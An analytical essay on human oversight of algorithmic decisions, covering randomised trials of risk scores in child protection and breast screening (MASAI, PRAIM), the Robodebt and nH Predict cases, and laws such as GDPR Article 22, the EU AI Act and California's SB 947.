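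Unlike Grimon and Mills's workers, these supervisors moved towards the score. The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in hospital admissions, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that callers had reported. Some of the fall may therefore have followed automatically from the extra placements. The fall also doesn't show whether those placements were good for the children.

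*Discretion in the Loop*, by Kara Schechtman and colleagues, studies a randomised trial of an algorithm-assisted advising programme at Georgia State University. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, advisors plausibly used context that the algorithm lacked to target about two thirds of their interventions, and their style of advising affected how students did. This is some of the best evidence that people add private information when they work with an algorithm outside a laboratory. But advisors can use such context and still give poor advice, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often their interventions succeeded.

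### Where a score made a difference

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that, across the research on pretrial and sentencing decisions, algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects. The effects were more than modest in the child-protection trials, where people also kept the final say. Several differences between these settings could explain the contrast, but no trial has varied them one at a time.

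One is how much the decision can achieve. An investigation can lead to services or to a child's removal from a dangerous home, while bail in Dane County apparently changed the behaviour of about one person in 20. Another is how much the score adds to what people already know. A model trained on an admissions office's past choices mostly predicts what officers or their colleagues would usually do. A score that summarises a family's history may give new information to a worker who has only a few minutes for each call.

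The trials also measured different things. Lee and colleagues recorded only admission decisions, so they could not have detected an improvement in how students later did. Griffin and colleagues recorded both decisions and outcomes, and found that decisions could change without a change in outcomes.

All these trials varied the score, and none randomly took away the freedom to overrule it. The child-protection results are therefore evidence for giving a useful score to people with discretion. To test whether the discretion itself helped, an agency would have to let some randomly chosen workers depart from the score and require others to follow it, or at least to get a supervisor's consent before departing from it.

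### What repeated use may change

Officials who use a score every day may come to trust it more, ignore it or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change. They separate the immediate effect of first seeing a score from two later effects. The habituation effect is the difference between using the score for the first time and using it after long experience. The skilling effect is the difference that past use makes once the score is taken away.

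Suppose an official who has never used a score gets 70% of cases right. When she first uses one, she gets 76% right, but after a year she pays less attention to the file and her accuracy falls to 73%. If the score then disappears, she gets only 66% right because she is out of practice. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect −3 and the skilling effect −4. Adopting the score for good has raised her accuracy by 3 points.

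Trials that show a score in some randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest, like the one in Dane County, are particularly prone to this problem. The same official handles cases with and without a score, so her unassisted decisions may change during the trial. In the example, comparing her assisted and unassisted cases after a year would suggest a benefit of up to 7 points, more than twice the true figure. The comparison can also understate the benefit. A judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases might learn which of its nine factors matter and apply them in the other half, which would make a useful tool seem to have no effect.

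Imai and colleagues checked whether scores in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulation to examine how the allocation of scored cases among judges can distort the estimated effect. It redistributes Dane County's scored cases among imaginary extra judges whose responses depend on how many scores they see. A court that plans to show every judge a score in every case therefore can't assume that results from a trial with scores in half the cases will carry over.

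A short trial may also miss a gradual decline in how much officials use the scores. Lee and colleagues note that sentencing judges in Virginia used risk scores less as time went on. A trial of only a few months might have made those scores look more influential than they proved to be.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising officials instead of cases. Some officials would always have the score, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it on different dates. Comparing new users with experienced ones would measure habituation, and comparing people who had just lost the score with those who never had it would measure skill lost or gained. But there are far fewer officials than cases, and a small court may not have enough judges to fill the groups.

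## Breast screening: trials in which a score sets the amount of checking

The trials in the last section varied whether officials saw a score, but not how many people looked at each case. Researchers have tested the amount of checking more directly in breast screening. In a large Swedish trial, they randomly chose which women's images an algorithm would score, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists examined those images.

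### Two readers for every image

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they agree that it looks suspicious, or still think so after discussing it, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. The second reading is required whatever the score, so the clearest image gets the same check as the most doubtful one. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that this doubles the human work although the vast majority of examinations are negative. The second reading finds few additional cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 second readings.

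Breast screening suits a test of required checks because there are many similar cases, few of which need action, and because both false alarms and missed cancers tend to be discovered. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer. A missed cancer often causes symptoms before the woman's next screening, and doctors call this an interval cancer. Selective labels are therefore a much smaller problem than in bail, except for cancers that grow too slowly to appear during the follow-up.

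### How MASAI assigned readers

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 opted out. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Sixteen radiologists read the images and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to work on.

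In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Images scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. It flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Lång and colleagues give the numbers for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

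| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, not flagged | 2 | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, extra high risk | 2 | 490 | 136 | 278 |

The 7% of women whose images had two readers accounted for 85% of the cancers found.

The radiologists could see the score before they looked at the image. Lång and colleagues did this deliberately, despite the usual advice to form an opinion first. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that an image was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was high-risk. The marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of the first look.

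The radiologists also kept a good deal of discretion. They could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together. They could also recall a woman because she had reported a symptom such as a lump, which the algorithm could not take into account because it was given only images. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls.

The radiologists also went against the algorithm. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier data, recalling all 490 flagged women would have added 301 recalls to a total of 861. Hernström and colleagues say that giving radiologists the final say kept false alarms down. That is plausible, but both papers were published before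 the follow-up was complete, so we can't tell from them how many of the women who were flagged but not recalled had cancer.

### Cancers found and readings saved

AI-supported screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), and standard screening found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls but only seven more false alarms (772 against 765).

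Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other (61,248 against 109,692), or about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's time for the first 40,000 women, at 50 examinations an hour. They had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and send more cases to consensus meetings, but the rate barely changed (3.8% against 3.7%).

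These early results couldn't show whether it was safe to remove the second reader from most examinations. The counts would not include cancers that the single reader missed, and a reader who had just seen a low score might be particularly likely to miss one. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers.

### What "non-inferior" means

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report that outcome:

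| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, a ratio of 1.20, in return for the savings in work. The whole confidence interval is below that limit, so AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning there is good evidence that it doesn't increase interval cancers by as much as 20%.

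The confidence interval also includes ratios above 1, so this result is not good evidence that the new arrangement reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference, which works out at 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a plausible range from 70 fewer to 28 more. A press release from *The Lancet*, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), announced that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

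The 20% limit is a value judgement about how much extra risk to accept in exchange for the saved work. The same data would have failed the test with a limit of 15%. A health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably have wanted that stricter limit, and would have needed a larger trial to meet it.

### Earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer when the trial began, but the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers. The difference is 65 because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

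Chance may explain some of the surplus. Some of these cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, so the women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the women didn't need. Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, since each harmless cancer found counts as a correct detection. Without the 65 surplus cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would be 273 out of 355, or about 77%.

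The types of cancer give some reassurance. Most of the extra ones were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening also found more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. About half of that increase was in high-grade cases, which are likely to become invasive, and none was in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help to show whether the extra cancers were early finds. If they were, the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds. Any effect on deaths would take longer to appear.

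### PRAIM: clear normals and a safety net

The German PRAIM study tested a different way of using a score. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every examination whatever the algorithm's result. The software labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed an alert only if a radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no prediction for the remaining examinations, about 42%.

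The alert is a required check that adds little work, because it interrupts the radiologist only when the algorithm is confident and she disagrees with it. It also comes after she has formed her own opinion. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the 154,891 examinations that the software had labelled normal.

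Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection was 17.6% higher with AI (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7), with a similar recall rate. This resembles the MASAI result, but the design is weaker because the radiologists chose when to use the AI software and could see the "normal" label in their list of cases before choosing. Some read the normal examinations with the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI software could not at first enlarge all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal label, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

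The easier cases therefore tended to end up in the AI group, which would make AI look worse at finding cancer. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%. To correct for the radiologists' habit, the researchers changed their analysis plan and gave more weight to examinations that, based on who read them and whether they had a normal label, were about equally likely to be in either group. More than half of the reported 17.6% comes from this correction. The correction is sensible, and a placebo test found almost no remaining difference where there should have been none. But it can adjust only for influences the researchers identified, whereas MASAI's random assignment should balance the others too. The PRAIM results also don't cover interval cancers, since the minimum follow-up was 200 days.

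### Risk and uncertainty

MASAI is the best evidence so far that a score can determine which cases should require a check. But its score measured the risk of cancer, whereas the proposal in this debate is to investigate highly uncertain cases. An image with a 95% chance of showing cancer is high-risk but not very uncertain. Under the referral condition, it might not need a second reader, because the obvious next step is to recall the woman.

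In screening, sorting by risk and sorting by uncertainty give much the same order. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome rises with the risk until the probability reaches 50%, then falls. Even in MASAI's extra-high-risk group, radiologists found cancer in only 28% of women, so the riskiest examinations were mostly also the most uncertain. In other fields, the two rules can select different people. In Burgess's parole table, a rule based on risk would first check the men with two to four points, 76% of whom violated parole, while a rule based on uncertainty would start with the men with seven to nine points, 44% of whom did.

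A low score can also be uncertain because the algorithm may have failed to recognise something. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), which uses Norwegian screening data, finds that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. A triage rule like MASAI's would have sent the other 55% to a single reader, although some of these may not have been visible to anybody.

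MASAI had checks for uncertainty, but the score didn't trigger them. If the software failed to score an image, which happened for 0.7% of women in the AI group, two radiologists read it. A radiologist who was unsure could call a consensus meeting. The trial kept these safeguards throughout, so it can't show how well the score would have worked without them.

### One package, with a person on every image

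MASAI changed several things at once. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, and radiologists saw the scores, with suspicious areas marked. They were also instructed to recall most of the women with the very highest scores. Fewer readers would normally find slightly fewer cancers, so the increase in detection probably came from the scores and marks, while triage reduced the workload. A trial could test this by giving some pairs of radiologists the marks without the triage, and some single readers the triage without the marks.

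Other studies have separated the parts to some extent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes part of a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than ordinary double reading, which suggests that a score can usefully trigger a review even when it doesn't guide the first readers. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial of a check that brings new information, whereas MASAI's second reader looked at the same image again. Among women with a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, the trial randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an extra MRI scan or none.

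At least one radiologist still looked at every woman's images in MASAI. Radiologists found only about one cancer per 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, which is a reason to consider leaving those examinations to the software alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. But the calculation uses data in which people did read those examinations, and it can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

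The results also depend on the place and the software. MASAI used one reading unit, one make of mammography machine, one AI system, and mostly experienced radiologists. Even with the same system, a cut-off may select different cases after an update. In the Norwegian data, the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with a newer version. When British researchers connected Google's mammography system to 12 screening sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

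NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (2026) announces a trial called EDITH, which began inviting women in November 2026. The trial is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and will test whether most images need only one specialist. Clinical staff will still make all the decisions.

### Why this is harder elsewhere

The most important advantage of breast screening is the quality of the score. In the Norwegian data, the newer version of Transpara has an AUC of 0.93, compared with at most 0.73 for the pretrial tools mentioned earlier. A weak score makes it hard to concentrate checks on the cases most likely to go wrong. In Burgess's table, the 11% of men with the lowest scores accounted for about 27% of the parole violations, so a board that gave a second review only to those men would have missed nearly three quarters of the violations.

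The check is also quick and mostly harmless, although a recall for more tests causes anxiety. A second reading takes about a minute and requires nothing of the woman, whereas people in bail and benefit cases may lose freedom or income while they wait. The woman and the radiologist both want to know whether she has cancer, but someone under investigation for fraud may have good reason to want the check to fail.

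Tax returns suit this kind of trial better than bail decisions do. There are millions of them, a thorough audit can establish whether a return was correct, and a tax office could randomly assign returns to different amounts of checking. But taxpayers can learn which entries trigger a review and change what they report, so a cut-off that worked during a trial might later stop working.

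## Failures on record and legal duties of human review

The MASAI researchers had a radiologist read every image and followed the women to count the cancers that screening had missed. The Australian government took much less care with welfare debts. From 2015 it removed most of the human checking from a process that had depended on it, and expanded the new system nationwide without properly evaluating the pilots.

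### Averaged income in Australia

The scheme, known as Robodebt, aimed to recover benefits from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how it began and why it lasted so long. A law blog post, barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces much of the overview from the inquiry's report.

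Software compared the earnings employers had reported to the tax office with those people had declared to the Department of Human Services. Officials had for years used such comparisons only to pick about 20,000 files a year for review, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer would read each file and contact the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply exact payment details.

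Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so averaging works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. His benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above $100 a fortnight. He declares everything correctly and owes nothing. But his $13,000 for the year averages $500 a fortnight, so the software calculates that he was overpaid by $200 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. It raises a debt of $2,600, and a 10% penalty brings the total to $2,860.

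The department had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The percentage doesn't measure the size of the differences, some of which may have been only a few dollars. Lawyers at a second department, responsible for welfare policy, also advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful.

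Many recipients never had a realistic chance to correct the figures. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years old, and it left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would use the website. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

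When a recipient doesn't reply, the agency has less information. Under the referral rules described earlier, that would usually be a reason to find out more, for example by writing to the employer. Robodebt's designers made it a reason to raise a debt, so the agency could settle a case on a discrepancy that would previously have led to an investigation.

Having a person approve each debt would probably not have been enough to fix the scheme. The department ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's total if nobody responded. Those staff gave recipients little protection because they followed the same rule with the same data. The older reviews had protected people better mainly because officers obtained new facts. Those officers had occasionally used averaging too, but usually when the recipient agreed that it matched a regular income.

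From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Newspapers soon ran many stories about wrong debts, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. But the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and, as the Royal Commission records, decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The government had to repay around 400,000 people, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

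Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people trusted the system partly because they find uncertainty hard to tolerate. That may be true of some staff, but the inquiry found better explanations for the scheme's survival. Ministers wanted large savings quickly. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely claimed that the method of calculating debts would stay the same. Senior officials were defending a policy they had chosen, so automation bias describes their conduct poorly, and training front-line staff to spot software errors would have done little to change it.

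The Commission's two recommendations on automation call for a clear way for people to seek review, plain explanations on departmental websites, publication of the rules and algorithms so that outside experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. They don't require anybody to approve each decision in advance, although iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's view that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre".

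### Reviewers allegedly tied to a forecast

An American lawsuit over nursing-home care concerns a process that included human reviewers. The insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary.

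The plaintiffs also allege that managers expected staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. If that target applied to each patient, a reviewer could extend a 20-day stay by only about five hours. If it applied to her average across patients, she could give one patient another week only by cutting a week from other patients' stays. Either way, she would have little discretion, however carefully she read the files.

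UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program makes coverage decisions. It says that the program is a guide to planning patients' care, and that the company decides coverage under the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. They rely partly on plan documents that promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so he did not find that the company had made its reviewers follow the algorithm.

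Press reports have often repeated another allegation from the case, that the program has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from appeals. The plaintiffs say that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and probably two reversals. Nobody would know whether the other 998 denials were correct, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. This is another form of the selective-labels problem, because an insurer learns that a denial was wrong only if somebody challenges it.

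### What such cases leave unknown

Inquiries and lawsuits begin with apparent failures, so a collection of them can't show how often automated systems fail, even if every finding is correct.

These cases also can't show whether people would have done better on their own. The department's 2014 analysis used the manually calculated debts as its standard, so it could not detect mistakes in the manual method. Human reviewers wrongly denied nursing-home claims before nH Predict existed, and I know of no good estimate of how many.

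However, automation changes the scale of mistakes. Suppose officers wrongly assess 10% of 20,000 cases a year, and software wrongly assesses 5% of a million. The software has half the error rate but harms 50,000 people instead of 2,000. A faulty rule also affects everyone whose circumstances it handles wrongly, whereas an officer's mistake may affect only one case. This is a good reason to test an automated rule before using it widely, however accurate the officials it replaces are on average.

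### Article 22 and the Uber fine

The best-known legal protection is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

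The protection in Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision is important and no person is involved in making it. The article contains little about how good the reviewer must be. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. The CNIL, the French regulator, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the case began with a 2020 complaint from a French human-rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the Dutch authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it detected possible fraud or if customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed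 low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated, and the authority found that the company hadn't told them enough about these automated decisions. The CNIL attributes the main violation to the "complete absence of human intervention".

The software flagged some drivers on suspicion of making unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and others on suspicion of accepting trips they did not intend to complete, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber says that these suspensions were usually brief and that it has never permanently removed a driver without human review. Uber has appealed, so the courts may change the findings or the fine.

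The law firm Mills & Reeve estimates in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that the fine is almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. That is about half the maximum under the GDPR, and only one larger GDPR fine was on record when Reuters reported the decision in Toby Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Article 22 therefore has some force. But the question before the authority was relatively simple, since it concluded that no person took part in the suspensions. The question would have been harder if an employee had spent ten seconds approving each one.

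The timing of a check also matters when fraud is suspected. A driver might take a long detour to overcharge a passenger or because a road is closed. If Uber investigates before suspending the driver, a dishonest one can overcharge a few more passengers, but if it suspends him first, an honest one loses wages until someone reviews the case. None of the accounts of the fine gives the share of suspensions that were mistaken, so we can't calculate which order does less harm.

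### Scores that someone else relies on

Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and explained in general terms how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

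The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's choice counted as a decision, nobody would owe the applicant a useful explanation, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

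This closes a gap, but it makes the trigger harder to apply, because someone has to establish how heavily the lender relies on the score. Counting how often decisions match scores isn't enough. The judge in the Dane County trial usually made the decision the PSA recommended even when the recommendation was hidden. A loan officer who refuses 95% of people with poor scores may be following the score, or may have refused most of them without it because of the same unpaid debts. A lender could find out by withholding the score from its staff in a random sample of applications.

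### Looser rules in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Mills & Reeve explain, organisations can now also base significant automated decisions on their own "legitimate interests", a ground that EU law doesn't accept for this purpose. They must tell people about the decisions and provide a way to contest them, including a review by a person. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so having an employee simply approve whatever the software produces shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules.

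In practice, the change moves more human review from before the decision to after it, and makes that review depend on someone asking for it. Mills & Reeve don't think the change would necessarily have made Uber's process lawful in Britain, because the company would still have needed these safeguards. An organisation that has them may act on an uncertain automated decision at once and leave the affected person to object.

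### The AI Act's power to disregard an output

From 2 December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The list includes recruitment and dismissal, credit scoring, public benefits, and some uses in policing and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

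Article 14 mostly guarantees discretion rather than requiring a check. A system can comply even if its overseer never looks at a particular applicant's file, as long as she could intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, two qualified people must separately confirm every match before anyone acts on it, however high the software's confidence score. This is a required check, although EU or national law can waive it in areas such as policing and border control.

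It is also easier to require a developer to provide an override button than to make an overseer good at using it. Making overseers aware of automation bias is sensible, but a warning about it would probably not have helped the monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment much, because they had no extra information to help them find errors.

### California's corroboration rule

California's new law on automated dismissals is closer to a required check. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", a person has to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use that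 output for the decision.

The law lets a reviewer corroborate an algorithm's output with personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, but also with the data behind that output. Suppose a warehouse worker's barcode scanner breaks, and software flags him as idle for two hours. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same two empty hours and may think she has confirmed the finding. If she asks his supervisor instead, she will learn that the scanner was broken. On a plain reading, either check could satisfy the law.

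Legislators had considered a stronger version. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft required employers to have a human reviewer "conduct an independent investigation" whenever they used automated output to assist with such a decision. That draft also prohibited employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions. The final text has no such ban and mentions online customer reviews as possible corroboration.

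Some parts of the law should help people discover and challenge bad decisions. The employer has to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and name somebody to contact. Employees can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. In a legal dispute, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden of proof matters because the law doesn't define "primarily", and a dismissed worker could hardly prove what a manager had relied on.

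The penalty is only $500 per violation. The National Law Review (2026) points out that the law doesn't let workers claim lost wages or compensation for distress, and that it doesn't cover gig workers. This presumably excludes people in the same position as the Uber drivers. A large employer might find it cheaper to pay an occasional penalty than to investigate every dismissal.

### Uncertainty in the four laws

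| Law | What triggers human involvement | What the person must do | Role of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An important decision that software would otherwise make alone | Take a real part in it, or reconsider it if the person affected objects | None |
| UK Act of 2025 | An objection to an important automated decision | Reconsider the decision | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a system for a listed purpose | Monitor the system, with the power to disregard or stop it | Indirect: overseers must be able to understand its limits |
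| California's SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on automated output | Find support for the decision | Indirect: an employer can't use output that nobody can corroborate |

Under these laws, whether a decision needs human review depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do and how large a part the software plays. None of them requires an extra check because an algorithm's output is uncertain.

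Basing review on the stakes of a decision can be reasonable. Suppose a wrongful dismissal does 100 units of harm and a wrong formal warning does two, and a review catches every mistake but takes effort equivalent to one unit of harm. If there is a 3% chance that a dismissal is wrong and a 40% chance that a warning is, reviewing the dismissal prevents three units of expected harm, and reviewing the warning prevents only 0.8. The employer should review the dismissal even though it is much less likely to be wrong. But a rule based on stakes alone requires the same review for every dismissal, when a contested fraud accusation may need interviews and a month of unexplained absence may need only a telephone call.

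Lawmakers would find it difficult to write uncertainty into these laws as a percentage. Employers and software companies would calculate the confidence scores themselves, and would have an incentive to report high ones. Many systems, including Robodebt's, don't produce a probability. Lawmakers could instead name signs of doubt that an outsider can verify. Two examples from Robodebt are official records that disagree and a letter that nobody has answered. Among the systems discussed earlier, Germany's tax law, with its risk flags, comes closest to this.

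### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws like these depend on oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. The others emphasise the official's discretion or demand "meaningful" human input. The policies appeal to values such as dignity and rights, but Green found that they rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects those values.

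In his reading, the vast majority of the research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that, if so, a legal requirement for oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because the agency can say that a person is in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can then blame a junior official who had little chance of catching the mistake.

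Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the first objection, at least when reviewers have the same information as the algorithm. The Allegheny hotline workers, who could consult other records, are a partial exception, though they still followed many of the wrong scores. A more accurate version of the objection is that oversight works poorly when reviewers have no new information and is still imperfect when they do.

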